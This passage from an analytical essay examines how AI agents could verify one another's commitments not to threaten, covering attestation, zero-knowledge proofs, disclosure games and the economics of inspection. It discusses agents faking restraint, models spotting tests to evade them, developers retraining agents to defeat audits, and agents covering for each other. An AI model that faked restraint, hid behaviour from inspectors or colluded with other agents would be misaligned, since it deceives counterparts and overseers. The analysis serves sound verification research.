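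The routine also has to withstand attempts by the model inside it to bypass it. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released, and its tests of them include finding and exploiting software flaws. A planner with such skills might bypass a badly built routine. The proof therefore has to cover the operating system and every other route by which the model could act, as well as the few lines that state the rule. This is a large engineering task, but the software is ordinary, and methods for proving how such software behaves already exist. The rival would also need confirmation that this software actually controls the agent.

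## Confirming that the inspected copy is the agent that will act

All these methods start from a program or a set of weights that one agent has given the other. When Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggested in 2022 that AGIs could let counterparts examine copies of them, a reader asked how anyone would know that the copy was genuine. One of the authors replied that the question was important. There was plenty of work on open-source game theory, the study of program games, but as far as the author knew, none of it really discussed how an agent could get enough evidence that it had received the other's actual code. The three had assumed that AGIs might solve the practical problems in ways humans can't anticipate, but the author conceded that AGIs might just as well find new ways to deceive each other.

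Suppose the agent of firm A gives the agent of firm B a file, and B's agent proves that the program in it never jams a rival's network. B's agent still needs answers to four questions:

- Is the file A's real program, or did A write it for the inspection?
- Is it the program that will control A's equipment during the dispute?
- Will it stay unchanged until the dispute is over?
- Could A have some other system make the threat?

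### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. If A publishes the hash of its program in January and hands over the file in June, B's agent can confirm that A had settled on this file by January. A therefore can't tailor the file to a later inspector, and several counterparts can check that they all received the same file.

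B's agent has to trust only the hash function, and hashing takes little compute even for large models. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a processor that hashes one gigabyte per second can hash them in less than two and a half minutes.

But a hash doesn't show what a machine is running, so A could publish the hash of a peaceful program that it never runs. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the same gap in digital credentials, since an agent can present valid ones while running a compromised model.

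The hash also has to cover more than the weights, because a peaceful model may make threats under different instructions. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated network that checks an agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) against approved versions before the agent runs.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation ties a hash to a running machine. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter. In outline, it works like this:

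1. The processor hashes the program as it loads it into the protected area.
2. B's agent sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a secret key tied to the chip.
4. B's agent checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the hash matches the file it inspected.

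The random number prevents A from reusing an old report. If every check succeeds, B's agent has evidence that the program it inspected is the one that genuine hardware launched. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on how well the protected area works, whether the reference hash is up to date, and how much one trusts the manufacturer's attestation system.

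*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says a verifier has to trust the manufacturer's master keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from clues such as timing. That trust is hard to justify in a serious dispute, because A has the chip in its own building and can attack it for as long as it likes. If A extracts the chip's signing key, it can sign a report for a program that isn't running.

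Attestation adds little overhead to running even a very large model, because the processor only has to hash the program and sign a short report. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents it as an efficient alternative to cryptographic proofs, whose overhead it describes as prohibitive.

The report should cover everything that affects the agent's behaviour. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents a system that measures the graphics processor, the agent's code, the software that coordinates it, the model, the user's inputs and any LoRAs (small add-on files that alter a model's behaviour). If the report left out the LoRAs, A could attach one that makes a peaceful model issue threats, and the model's hash would still match.

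Even a complete report describes the program only at the moment it was measured. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools. B's agent can ask for a new report every few minutes, but A might change its agent between reports. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that attests to whether an agent's observed actions stay within its authorised job. This can catch a change regardless of its cause, but only after the agent has acted, which is too late if its first forbidden action is catastrophic.

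A better safeguard is to have the attested program create a signing key that never leaves the protected area and sign every message with it. A can still replace the program, but the new one can't sign with the old key, so B's agent notices at the next message.

### Checking outputs by re-running or by proof

An agent that holds a full copy of its counterpart's model can also check individual messages by running the copy on the same input and comparing the output with the message. This takes about as much computation as producing the message did, but besides the weights, the checker needs the complete input and any random numbers the model used.

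If A wants to keep its weights secret, it can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, A can prove that the model it committed to earlier produces a given output from a given input. A's agent writes each step of the calculation as equations between whole numbers. B's agent then tests random combinations of these equations instead of repeating the calculation, and a false calculation would almost certainly fail. B's agent has to rely on cryptographic assumptions but doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

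These proofs take far more computation than attestation. The table gives figures for three systems, measured on different hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports the figures for the other two, his own Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve. Tokens are words or word fragments.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
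|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows each stretch of 1,024 tokens. According to Song, producing the proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the same input. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims that its method can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

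A also has to commit to its weights in a form that suits the proof system. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that this takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for its largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. A only has to do this once for each version of its weights.

Sable's proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary hardware rounds differently depending on the order of its operations, and one different token can change everything that follows, so Solberg fixes every rounding step in advance. The resulting model picks the same next token as the original only 86.3 per cent of the time. If B's agent inspected the original, the proof doesn't cover the program it inspected. A would have to deploy the whole-number version and let B's agent inspect that one.

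Song proposes proofs that work with ordinary rounding and check only a random sample of the calculation. At the default settings, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song mainly wants to catch companies that secretly run a cheaper model, which would corrupt most of the calculation. A threat can be a few words long, so B's agent would need a much stricter check.

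A proof also covers only one output, not everything A's machines do, and stricter settings would not fix this. Song notes that the proof shows that a company has a valid record of the calculation, but not which processor did it. B's agent could ignore any message that lacks a proof. This is enough for offers, which have no effect until B's agent accepts them, but it does nothing against jamming, which doesn't need B's agent to accept anything.

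### Building a successor together, or relying on a third party

The two agents could build a new program instead of checking an existing one. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems might commit themselves credibly by, for example, deploying a subagent bound to instructions that others can audit, or locking a successor into a policy.

In the most thorough version, the agents agree on source code, compile it separately, and compare hashes of the resulting programs. Both then watch the program load onto a machine that neither can open alone. They know that the program is genuine because they wrote it, that it is running because they saw it start, and that it stays unchanged as long as both guard the machine. Building the program together also avoids the delay between locking in a successor and letting the other side verify it. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that two AIs could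 lock in incompatible demands during that delay.

Each side still has to trust the hardware and the software that converts the source code. If the successor includes a neural network that A trained, B's agent also has to search the weights for planted behaviour, and it may miss some. The agents could train a network together, but training a large one would be extremely expensive. A short program, perhaps wrapped around an open model that neither side trained, would cost much less.

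The harder problem is that the new agent does not bind the old ones. If A's original agent keeps control of A's network equipment, B's agent has verified a program that does not control the jamming. Both sides would have to give the new agent control of the means of harm as well as the electricity in dispute. A's owner might also switch the new agent off. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that users can get around a commitment built into an agent's weights by shutting the agent down.

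A third party could also host both agents on its own machines. It could then confirm, with little extra computation, which programs are running and that nobody has replaced them. Both sides would have to trust it with their secrets, and powerful agents in a serious dispute may not find anyone they both trust.

A lighter option is for the third party to inspect an agent and issue a certificate. Chan and colleagues leave open how a counterpart could verify that a certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with. They also describe the failure of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. A lax certifier of agents would likewise attract untrustworthy ones, because they most need a certificate to appear trustworthy.

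### Threats made by another system

A restrained agent gives its counterpart little protection if the agent's owner can use a different system to make threats. In the 2022 discussion, a reader suggested that an AGI could let its counterpart read the code on the machine it was communicating from, but noted that the inspected AGI could still be a modified copy of a more powerful one elsewhere. The counterpart might have to track every copy, including offline ones set to start on a certain date.

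Chan and colleagues mention that an agent could divide a harmful task among several subagents. They suggest giving agents identifiers that link each subagent to the agent that created it, but a firm planning a threat has a strong incentive to leave the identifier off. Checks can also stop too early. In the simulation that *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* describes, the check runs once, when a request first enters the network, so it doesn't cover agents in other organisations that the request reaches later.

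B's agent could prove that A's program never makes threats through another system, either by creating one or by instructing one, but A's owner can create such a system without the program's help. Verifying which systems can do the damage may be more useful. If only a few of A's machines can reach B's network, B's agent can ask to inspect the software on all of them and can block all other machines. This works when the harm requires something rare, such as physical access or special equipment, but not when any rented server could cause it.

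Another option is to make the threat unprofitable. Suppose A can receive the electricity only through its verified program, and that program refuses anything B gave up under threat. Threatening B through a second system would then gain A nothing. However, the program would need to recognise such threats, and B's agent might fake one to escape a deal it regretted.

### What inspection gives away

Suppose A's agent prefers no deal to getting less than 40 per cent of the electricity, and B's agent prefers no deal to getting less than 30 per cent. Both then prefer any deal that gives A between 40 and 70 per cent to no deal. If B's agent finds A's limit by reading a copy of its program, it can offer 41 per cent and refuse to go higher. It can also rehearse the negotiation against the copy thousands of times to learn which kinds of pressure work, and it may discover where A's network is easiest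 to attack.

Mutual inspection reduces the bargaining disadvantage because A's agent learns B's limit too. It doesn't protect either agent's weak points.

DiGiovanni and Clifton model a way for agents to disclose private information only to counterparts that have committed to suitable behaviour. Each player has private information, called its type, and everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. After learning its type, each player submits a device, which could be a program. One part of the device determines whether to disclose the player's type to each of the others, depending on the devices they submitted. The other part chooses an action, which can depend on the other devices, what their owners have disclosed, and a random signal that everyone sees. Players can withhold their type but cannot disclose a false one.

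DiGiovanni and Clifton's main theorem is that an outcome can be an equilibrium if the players could produce it by some joint plan based on everyone's types, and if each player, whatever its type, expects a payoff at least as high as it could guarantee itself against the others. This guaranteed payoff is calculated assuming that the other players share their information with one another, tell this player nothing, and try to keep its payoff low. They also prove that no other outcome can be an equilibrium.

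The devices behind the theorem resemble the exact-copy program. Each one discloses its owner's type to the players who submitted the agreed devices and, if everyone did, carries out its part of the agreed plan. If one player submits something else, the other players' devices disclose nothing to that player, share their information with each other and punish it. The player then gets no more than its guarantee, so it has no reason to switch.

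An earlier theorem by Forges covers players who cannot disclose their types. It also requires that no player gain by acting as if it had a different type. This requirement excludes many efficient deals, because a weak player would claim the terms meant for a strong one. Verified disclosure prevents a weak player from doing this.

DiGiovanni and Clifton show the value of conditions with an example of a war over territory, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar. The figures here are illustrative. Country 1 proposes a division of a territory worth 1, and if country 2 refuses, they fight and each loses 0.1 whatever the outcome. Country 2 wins the territory with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so a strong country 2 accepts no less than 0.6 and a weak one no less than 0.2. Country 1 thinks the two equally likely. It gets 0.5 on average by offering 0.2 and only 0.4 by offering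 0.6, so it offers 0.2. A strong country 2 refuses, and the war leaves it with 0.6 on average and country 1 with 0.2.

Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without that knowledge, country 1 would not attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Once it knows the weak point, it attacks. If the attack takes another 0.3 from country 2, inspection leaves country 2 with 0.3 instead of 0.6, so it refuses inspection and fights.

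Conditional disclosure lets country 2 admit the inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to leave the weak point alone and give a strong country 2 a share of 0.7. Country 1 then gets the remaining 0.3, and both do better than in the war.

The devices recognise only the agreed devices, so they are as fragile as exact matching. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also extend the ε-grounded program so that it determines disclosure as well as action. A player who deviates can gain at most u(1/(1 − ε)² − 1) from the occasional unconditional move, where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 8 and ε is 0.01, the limit is about 0.16.

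DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that, in practice, it is hard for a player to demonstrate that the device it shows is the one that will act. They add that a counterpart who reads the whole source code may learn private information before any device has agreed to disclose it. One remedy is to separate the strategy code from the code for private information and show only the strategy code.

Another option is to have copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out more than the devices allow. The box provides security but makes no decisions, so the agents don't need a mediator. They must still trust the box, and each must establish that the other's copy is genuine.

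### When refusing inspection is bad news

An agent with nothing to hide might be expected to welcome inspection. Suppose there are five kinds of agent, equally common, with a 90, 70, 50, 30 or 10 per cent chance of honouring a mutual agreement to refrain. If none allows inspection, a counterpart assumes the average chance, 50 per cent, so the 90 and 70 per cent kinds gain by allowing it. The average among those that still refuse then falls to 30 per cent, so the 50 per cent kind gains by allowing it too. That lowers the average to 20 per cent, and the 30 per cent kind follows. Only the worst kind still refuses, so the counterpart can infer that any agent refusing inspection has a 10 per cent chance of honouring the agreement.

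Economists call this process unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite research on several conditions that stop it, including uncertainty about whether an agent can prove anything. For example, half of all agents might be restrained, and 40 per cent of those might run on hardware without attestation or on networks that nobody can interpret. If every threatening agent refuses inspection and every restrained agent that can pass inspection accepts it, about 29 per cent of uninspected agents would be restrained. A counterpart that treated all uninspected agents as dangerous would start some needless conflicts.

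The computing and time that verification requires also stop unravelling. An agent may decline because a proof takes 50 times as much computing as the decision itself, or because it has no time to build a successor.

Inspection can also reveal a second secret along with the one in question. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes a country that can disclose either both its strength and a weak point or neither. If that country is strong, it has good reason to keep inspectors out, even though the other country would like to know that it is strong. The other country would then mistake a strong country for a weak one if it took the refusal as a sign of weakness.

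### Proving restraint and nothing else

An agent could avoid that last problem by proving its restraint without revealing its other secrets, which cryptography allows in principle. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in 1986 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any statement with a proof that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof. A's agent could publish a hash of its program. It could then prove in zero knowledge that it has a valid formal proof, at most k characters long, that the program with this hash Refrains towards B's program. B's agent would learn that the proof exists without seeing the program.

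Two DUPOCs both Refrain because each can reason about the other's code, which they can't do if both programs are completely hidden. But the agents could publish the rule that decides when they refrain and hide only the rest, such as the lowest offer they would accept. This resembles DiGiovanni and Clifton's suggestion to separate the strategy from the private information. It also suits an agent whose actions all pass through a short routine, since the routine can be public while the model behind it stays secret.

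No formal proof of restraint exists for a large neural network, but an agent could prove the results of tests. Suppose B's agent chooses 3,000 simulated disputes, and A's agent proves what its committed model does in each. If every dispute takes 4,096 tokens, then at the rate Solberg reports, the proofs would cost about $190 and take a little over three days on one graphics processor. If the model made no threats in any of the disputes, the upper bound on its threat rate would be about 0.1 per cent, as in ordinary testing.

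Sable's proofs could leak A's weights, though, because they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak them, and bringing the bound down to one in a million would take 3 million. A would therefore need a system that hides the weights, such as FlashProve. The model's answers would also have to stay hidden, because they reveal which offers it accepts. Instead of disclosing them, A's agent could prove that an agreed filter examined each answer and found no threat, but the result would be only as reliable as the filter.

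Whichever kind of proof A's agent gives, it applies only to the program or model with a particular hash. B's agent still needs attestation, or something that does the same job, to show that the machine that can do the jamming is running that program or model. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a trusted execution environment will run whatever code it receives and can't verify that an agent's intent is legitimate. B's agent therefore needs both attestation and a proof of restraint. If both became easy to provide without revealing secrets, an agent could no longer cite secrecy as a reason to refuse inspection, and its refusal would be stronger evidence that it plans to threaten.

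## What happens when restraint can be faked or hidden

Any inspection that relies on evidence instead of proof is sometimes wrong. Its miss rate q is the chance that it passes an agent that will threaten, and its false alarm rate r is the chance that it rejects a restrained one. The standoff game gives a rough idea of how accurate an inspection must be before an agent does better by being restrained than by faking restraint. The figures below are illustrative and depend on the game's payoffs.

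### When faking pays

A conditionally restrained agent inspects its counterpart, then Refrains if the counterpart passes and Threatens if it fails. A faker presents itself as restrained but will threaten. It gets 8 if it passes inspection, which happens with probability q, and 2 if it fails, so its average payoff is 8q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 6q. An honest agent that always passes gets 5, so faking gives a higher average payoff only if q is above 0.5.

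That limit is high only because a successful threat in this game is worth just 8. If it were worth 32, q could be no higher than 0.1, and if it were worth 302, no higher than 0.01. An inspection that is good enough for everyday disputes may be far too weak for one over something very valuable.

False alarms lower the average payoff of honest agents. Suppose two restrained agents inspect each other, and each independently has a probability r = 0.1 of wrongly rejecting the other and choosing Threaten. Both Refrain with probability 0.81 and get 5 each. With probability 0.09, a given agent Threatens while the other Refrains, and it gets 8. The reverse is equally likely and gives it 1. Both Threaten with probability 0.01 and get 2 each. Each agent therefore averages 4.88, and the limit on q falls to 0.48. In general, honest agents average 5 − r − 2r².

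| False alarm rate (r) | Average payoff to an honest agent | Highest miss rate (q) at which faking does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.88 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 4.52 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.33 |

The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested on models with hidden behaviours missed 42 per cent of them. An inspection with that miss rate would still deter fakers in this game if it rejected no more than 30 per cent of restrained agents. Their experiment did not measure how often the tool would reject restrained agents.

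A false alarm also benefits the agent that raises it, which gets 8 while its honest counterpart gets 1. If the counterpart's false alarm rate stays at 0.1, an agent can increase its average payoff from 4.88 to 6 by increasing its own rate from 0.1 to 0.5. An agent could therefore make threats without faking restraint, by using an inspector that often raises false alarms and blaming the threats on honest error. A counterpart has to check how an agent inspects others as well as what it does afterwards.

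Some fakers will threaten only occasionally. If an agent threatens in a share z of its standoffs, its average payoff is 5 + 3z when it passes inspection and 1 + z when it fails, so it gains from faking restraint unless the inspection rejects it with probability at least 3z/(4 + 2z). For an agent that threatens in one standoff out of a hundred, the required probability is about 0.75 per cent. If the agent picks the occasion at random, a single simulated standoff exposes it 1 per cent of the time, which is enough. But simulations never expose an agent that threatens only in situations they leave out.

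### How many fakers conditional restraint can survive

Whether an agent should be restrained depends on how many fakers it is likely to meet. Suppose a share f of its possible counterparts are fakers, the rest are conditionally restrained, and the inspection raises no false alarms. A conditionally restrained agent gets 5 when it meets another of its kind. When it meets a faker, it gets 1 if the inspection misses the faker, which happens with probability q, and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2 − q. Its average payoff across all counterparts is therefore 5 − f(3 + q). An agent that threatens openly gets 2 from everyone, so conditional restraint is better when f is below 3/(3 + q).

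With q at 0.42, conditional restraint is worthwhile until about 88 per cent of counterparts are fakers. The limit is high because an agent that trusts a faker ends up only 1 point worse off than if it had threatened too. If trusting a faker were ruinous, with a payoff of −100 instead of 1, conditional restraint would stop being worthwhile once about 6.5 per cent of counterparts were fakers.

Faking can become the better choice long before open threats do. A faker in this population averages 2 + 6q(1 − f), which is more than a restrained agent gets when f is above (3 − 6q)/(3 − 5q) and less when f is below it. This threshold is 96 per cent when q is 0.1, 53 per cent when q is 0.42 and 11 per cent when q is 0.49. A small loss of accuracy near the limit can therefore turn a mostly honest population into one where every agent would do better to fake.

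### When a change of plan leaves no trace

Mutual restraint collapses if inspection can't distinguish restrained agents from fakers at all. Duclaux and colleagues prove this in a version of the program game where each program receives some observation about the other, which may reveal much less than its code would. An undetectable deviation is a change in what an agent will do that doesn't change anything its counterpart can observe. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any observation that program might receive and any action the player wants, some replacement program looks the same to the counterpart and takes that action.

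The theorem concerns pure equilibria, in which players don't choose their programs at random. If both players have undetectable deviations, the game has exactly the same pure equilibrium outcomes as it would without inspection. In the standoff game, the only such outcome is that both players make threats.

To prove this, suppose agents A and B have submitted programs that form an equilibrium, but A would do better with a different action, given what B's program does. A can then submit a program that takes the better action and looks the same to B's program, which therefore acts as it did before. A gains, which contradicts the assumption that the programs were an equilibrium. Each agent's action must therefore already be a best reply to the other's, so the pair of actions is an equilibrium of the game without inspection. Conversely, for any pure equilibrium of that game, each agent can submit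 a program that always plays its part. Neither agent's choice of program can then affect the other's action, so neither gains by switching.

In the standoff game, restraint fails if even one player can deviate undetected. The first half of the proof applies to that player alone, so it must play its best reply, which in this game is to threaten whatever the other player does. The other player can guarantee itself 2 by always threatening, and against a threat, only threatening gets it 2. Both therefore threaten, even if the first player can read the second perfectly.

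Duclaux and colleagues use black-box testing as an example. If B sees only how A's program behaves on a set of test inputs, A can change how the program behaves on every other input without B noticing. Such tests deter threats only if A's program can't tell a real standoff from a test, and language models often can tell tests from ordinary use.

The condition is strong, however, because it requires every program to have a threatening double. If even one restrained program can't be imitated by a threatening one, the theorem no longer applies, and two agents may be able to base mutual restraint on that program alone. A short routine that blocks harmful actions is a good candidate.

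### How much a counterpart has to see

Most real cases would fall somewhere between seeing nothing and seeing everything. Duclaux and colleagues studied such cases with eight simple programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives the probability that it is facing each of the eight. It works out what it would do against each one and adds up the probabilities of those with which it would cooperate. If the total reaches a fixed level, called its caution, it cooperates, so a program with caution 0.8 has to be at least 80 per cent sure that it is facing a program with which it would cooperate.

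The probabilities come from either a behavioural signal, which tends to make programs that act alike towards the eight programs hard to tell apart, or a syntactic signal, which tends to do the same for programs with similar code. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. It runs from 0, where a program learns nothing, to 1, where it knows which program it faces. At 0.5 it is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were guessing among three equally likely programs.

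The researchers went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at several levels of caution. At each step they computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which successful programs become more common. Full cooperation appeared at a sharp threshold:

| Caution | Threshold with behavioural signals | Threshold with syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
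| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With behavioural signals and caution 0.8, for example, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at transparency 0.47. At 0.48 there is a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached one. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. At caution 1, cooperation requires complete transparency, because otherwise the signals can't rule out any program.

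Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so two agents that can see each other perfectly may still both threaten if each expects the other to. With only partial transparency, DUPOC also loses its guarantee against exploitation. It can still prove how each possible opponent would behave if that opponent knew it was facing DUPOC, but its actual opponent may be one it considered unlikely.

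The exact thresholds mean little outside this experiment, which covers only eight toy programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also depend on an assumption about two pairings that involve DUPOC, whose outcomes depend on an open question about the length of proofs. The main results assume that DUPOC fails to find a proof in time. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in some ranges of low transparency and then disappears again.

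More seriously for the study of faking, nobody designed any of the eight programs to pass for another. A real faker could change one word of a restrained program, leaving the code almost identical. A signal can also score high on the transparency measure while failing at the most important task, which is telling a restrained program from its imitator. For example, a signal that identifies six of the eight programs exactly but cannot tell the other two apart scores 0.92, even if those two are a restrained program and its imitator.

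Duclaux and colleagues draw a warning from the result for developers who want their AI agents to check one another. Mutual cooperation between those agents would mean covering for each other, so the developers would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### Seeing only how similar the other agent is

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that two agents can cooperate even if all they learn about each other is how similar they are. In their simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

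If both players choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, creating a gap of 0.1, its own agent defects 20 per cent of the time and the other agent 10 per cent. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and the opponent's defection lowers it by 3, so the player gains 0.2 but loses 0.3, leaving it worse off by 0.1.

The same change raises the player's average payoff from 5 to 5.16 in the standoff game, where the incentive to threaten is stronger. An agent gains 3 by threatening a counterpart that refrains, and loses 4 if it refrains and the counterpart threatens. To keep both thresholds at 1, the measure of difference would have to react at least three times as strongly to a gap between them. A similarity score that prevents threats in one dispute may therefore fail in another where threats are more profitable.

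Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a suitable similarity score can support every outcome that full transparency can, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to. The score in their proof is 0 if both players submitted the agreed policies and 1 if either did not. This is still exact matching, but it is done by whoever computes the score. The agents see only the result, so they have to trust a party or device that sees the policies.

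Neural networks needed preparatory training to learn even partial cooperation of this kind. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of networks in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other, all 26 pairs ended in or very near mutual defection. When they first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against randomly generated networks, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation, with an average payoff slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection. They caution that a network that can distinguish copies from random networks may be unable to distinguish a cooperative opponent from an uncooperative one that has also been trained, such as a skilled faker.

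Language models already respond to similarity scores, though not always for good reasons. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma and sampled ten decisions at each score. Six of the models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and switched to full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, and above that its cooperation fell back to zero.

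Many of the models reasoned that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Kundu and colleagues turn the reasoning into a formal rule, in which an agent that considers a change of strategy assumes that its counterpart will make the same change with a probability equal to their similarity. Applied to the standoff game, the rule supports mutual restraint only if similarity is at least 75 per cent. (Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking which policy a player should submit, which is an ordinary strategic choice.)

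The models were poor judges of whether a similarity score meant anything. They responded in much the same way whichever set of questions the score came from, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were pure noise. Three models cooperated to some extent when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Models that read an opponent's written reasoning and judged the similarity themselves consistently concluded that the two were very similar. A faker might therefore fool such a model with just a high score or a familiar style of reasoning, without resembling it.

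### When inspection is costly

If inspection takes effort, agents will sometimes skip it, which leaves room for fakers. The economist Robert Frank studied this problem in people. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) argued that a person who blushes when lying may be embarrassed at the time but gains from being known as a blusher wherever trust matters. Frank's later book, as described by Collins (2012) in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, treats guilt and anger as commitment devices because they make people keep promises and punish cheats when a purely calculating person would not.

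In Frank's account, honest people have not driven out the dishonest because detecting character takes effort. When nearly everyone is honest, checking isn't worth the trouble, and the few who mimic honesty prosper. As they multiply, checking becomes worthwhile and mimicry loses its advantage. As Living Economics summarises in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, the share of defectors is larger when detecting character takes more effort.

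The standoff game gives the same result. Suppose inspection is perfect but lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.1, and a share f of agents threaten. A restrained agent averages 5 − 4f if it skips the inspection and 5 − 3f − 0.1 if it inspects, so inspecting is better only if f is above 0.1. When 10 per cent of agents threaten and about 52 per cent of the restrained ones inspect, all three kinds of agent average 4.6. If inspection lowers the payoff by 0.3 instead, the three averages are equal only when 30 per cent of agents threaten.

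The balance is fragile here because small departures from it grow if the more successful kinds of agent spread. But a population made up only of threateners stays that way. Frank's honest people are better off because they can use what they learn to find honest partners, while an agent in a standoff usually can't choose its counterpart.

Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, gives a more general model, whose examples range from a minor with a fake driving licence to a Tutsi posing as a Hutu during the Rwandan genocide. He compares mimicry to bluffing in poker. An inspector can investigate anyone who claims to be genuine. Each investigation costs d, each mimic who gets through costs l, and an investigation misses a mimic with probability q but never rejects a genuine person. Investigating is worthwhile if the share of mimics among those who claim to be genuine exceeds

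d / (l(1 − q)).

If the inspector investigates some claimants but not all, the share of mimics settles at exactly this value. If it were higher, the inspector would investigate more and mimicry would fall, and if it were lower, the reverse would happen. The formula doesn't include the benefit of passing, so a larger reward for mimics leads to more investigation but not to more mimicry. The standoff game shows the same pattern. Raising the prize for a successful threat from 8 to 20 leaves the share of threateners at 10 per cent, but about 84 per cent of restrained agents must then inspect.

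Higher stakes for both sides can therefore make mimicry rarer. Fearon suggests this might help explain why surprisingly few people try to pass as members of another group during genocides. The effect reverses once the inspector is investigating everybody. If investigations are not very accurate, some people will still try to pass despite being certain to be investigated, and more will try as the stakes rise. In the standoff game, this happens when q is above 0.5, because a faker then gains even if every restrained agent inspects it.

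### Whether inspection and concealment improve together

Better concealment makes an agent harder to catch and, up to a point, leads the inspector to investigate more often. Suppose an investigation costs 1, a missed mimic costs 100, and q is the chance that an investigation fails to detect a mimic. In Fearon's formula, as long as the inspector investigates only some claimants, mimics make up 2 per cent of them when q is 0.5 and 10 per cent when q is 0.9. If q reaches 0.99, an investigation is not worth its cost even when every claimant is a mimic, so the inspector stops investigating.

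Biologists call such contests arms races. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* says they can end in a standoff, with both sides investing just to stay level, or one side can pull ahead. It cites Frank's argument that investment in scrutiny grows with the losses from meeting cheats, and adds that investment in manipulation might likewise grow with the gains from cheating. If so, scrutiny and manipulation should both be most intense in disputes where the most is at stake.

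For AI agents, concealment and detection are likely to improve together because the same knowledge serves both. A developer that understands how auditors find hidden behaviour can run their tools on its own agent and retrain it until they find nothing. Mutual inspection makes this easier, because if agent A can read agent B's program, it can also read the part that inspects A and prepare for it. B can limit the damage by making A commit to a program, through a published hash, before B draws its test cases at random. B can also keep a copy of A's program and re-examine it with later tools, which may find behaviour that today's tools miss, but this helps little if the standoff is over by then.

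Because DUPOC relies on sound proofs, an agent faking restraint can't make it prove something false, even by learning exactly how it searches. The faker may still exploit a loose definition of a threat or hand over a counterfeit program. Inspectors therefore have a lasting advantage when the code is short and explicit, but with large networks the advantage may lie with whoever is hiding something.

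### When one agent is the better inspector

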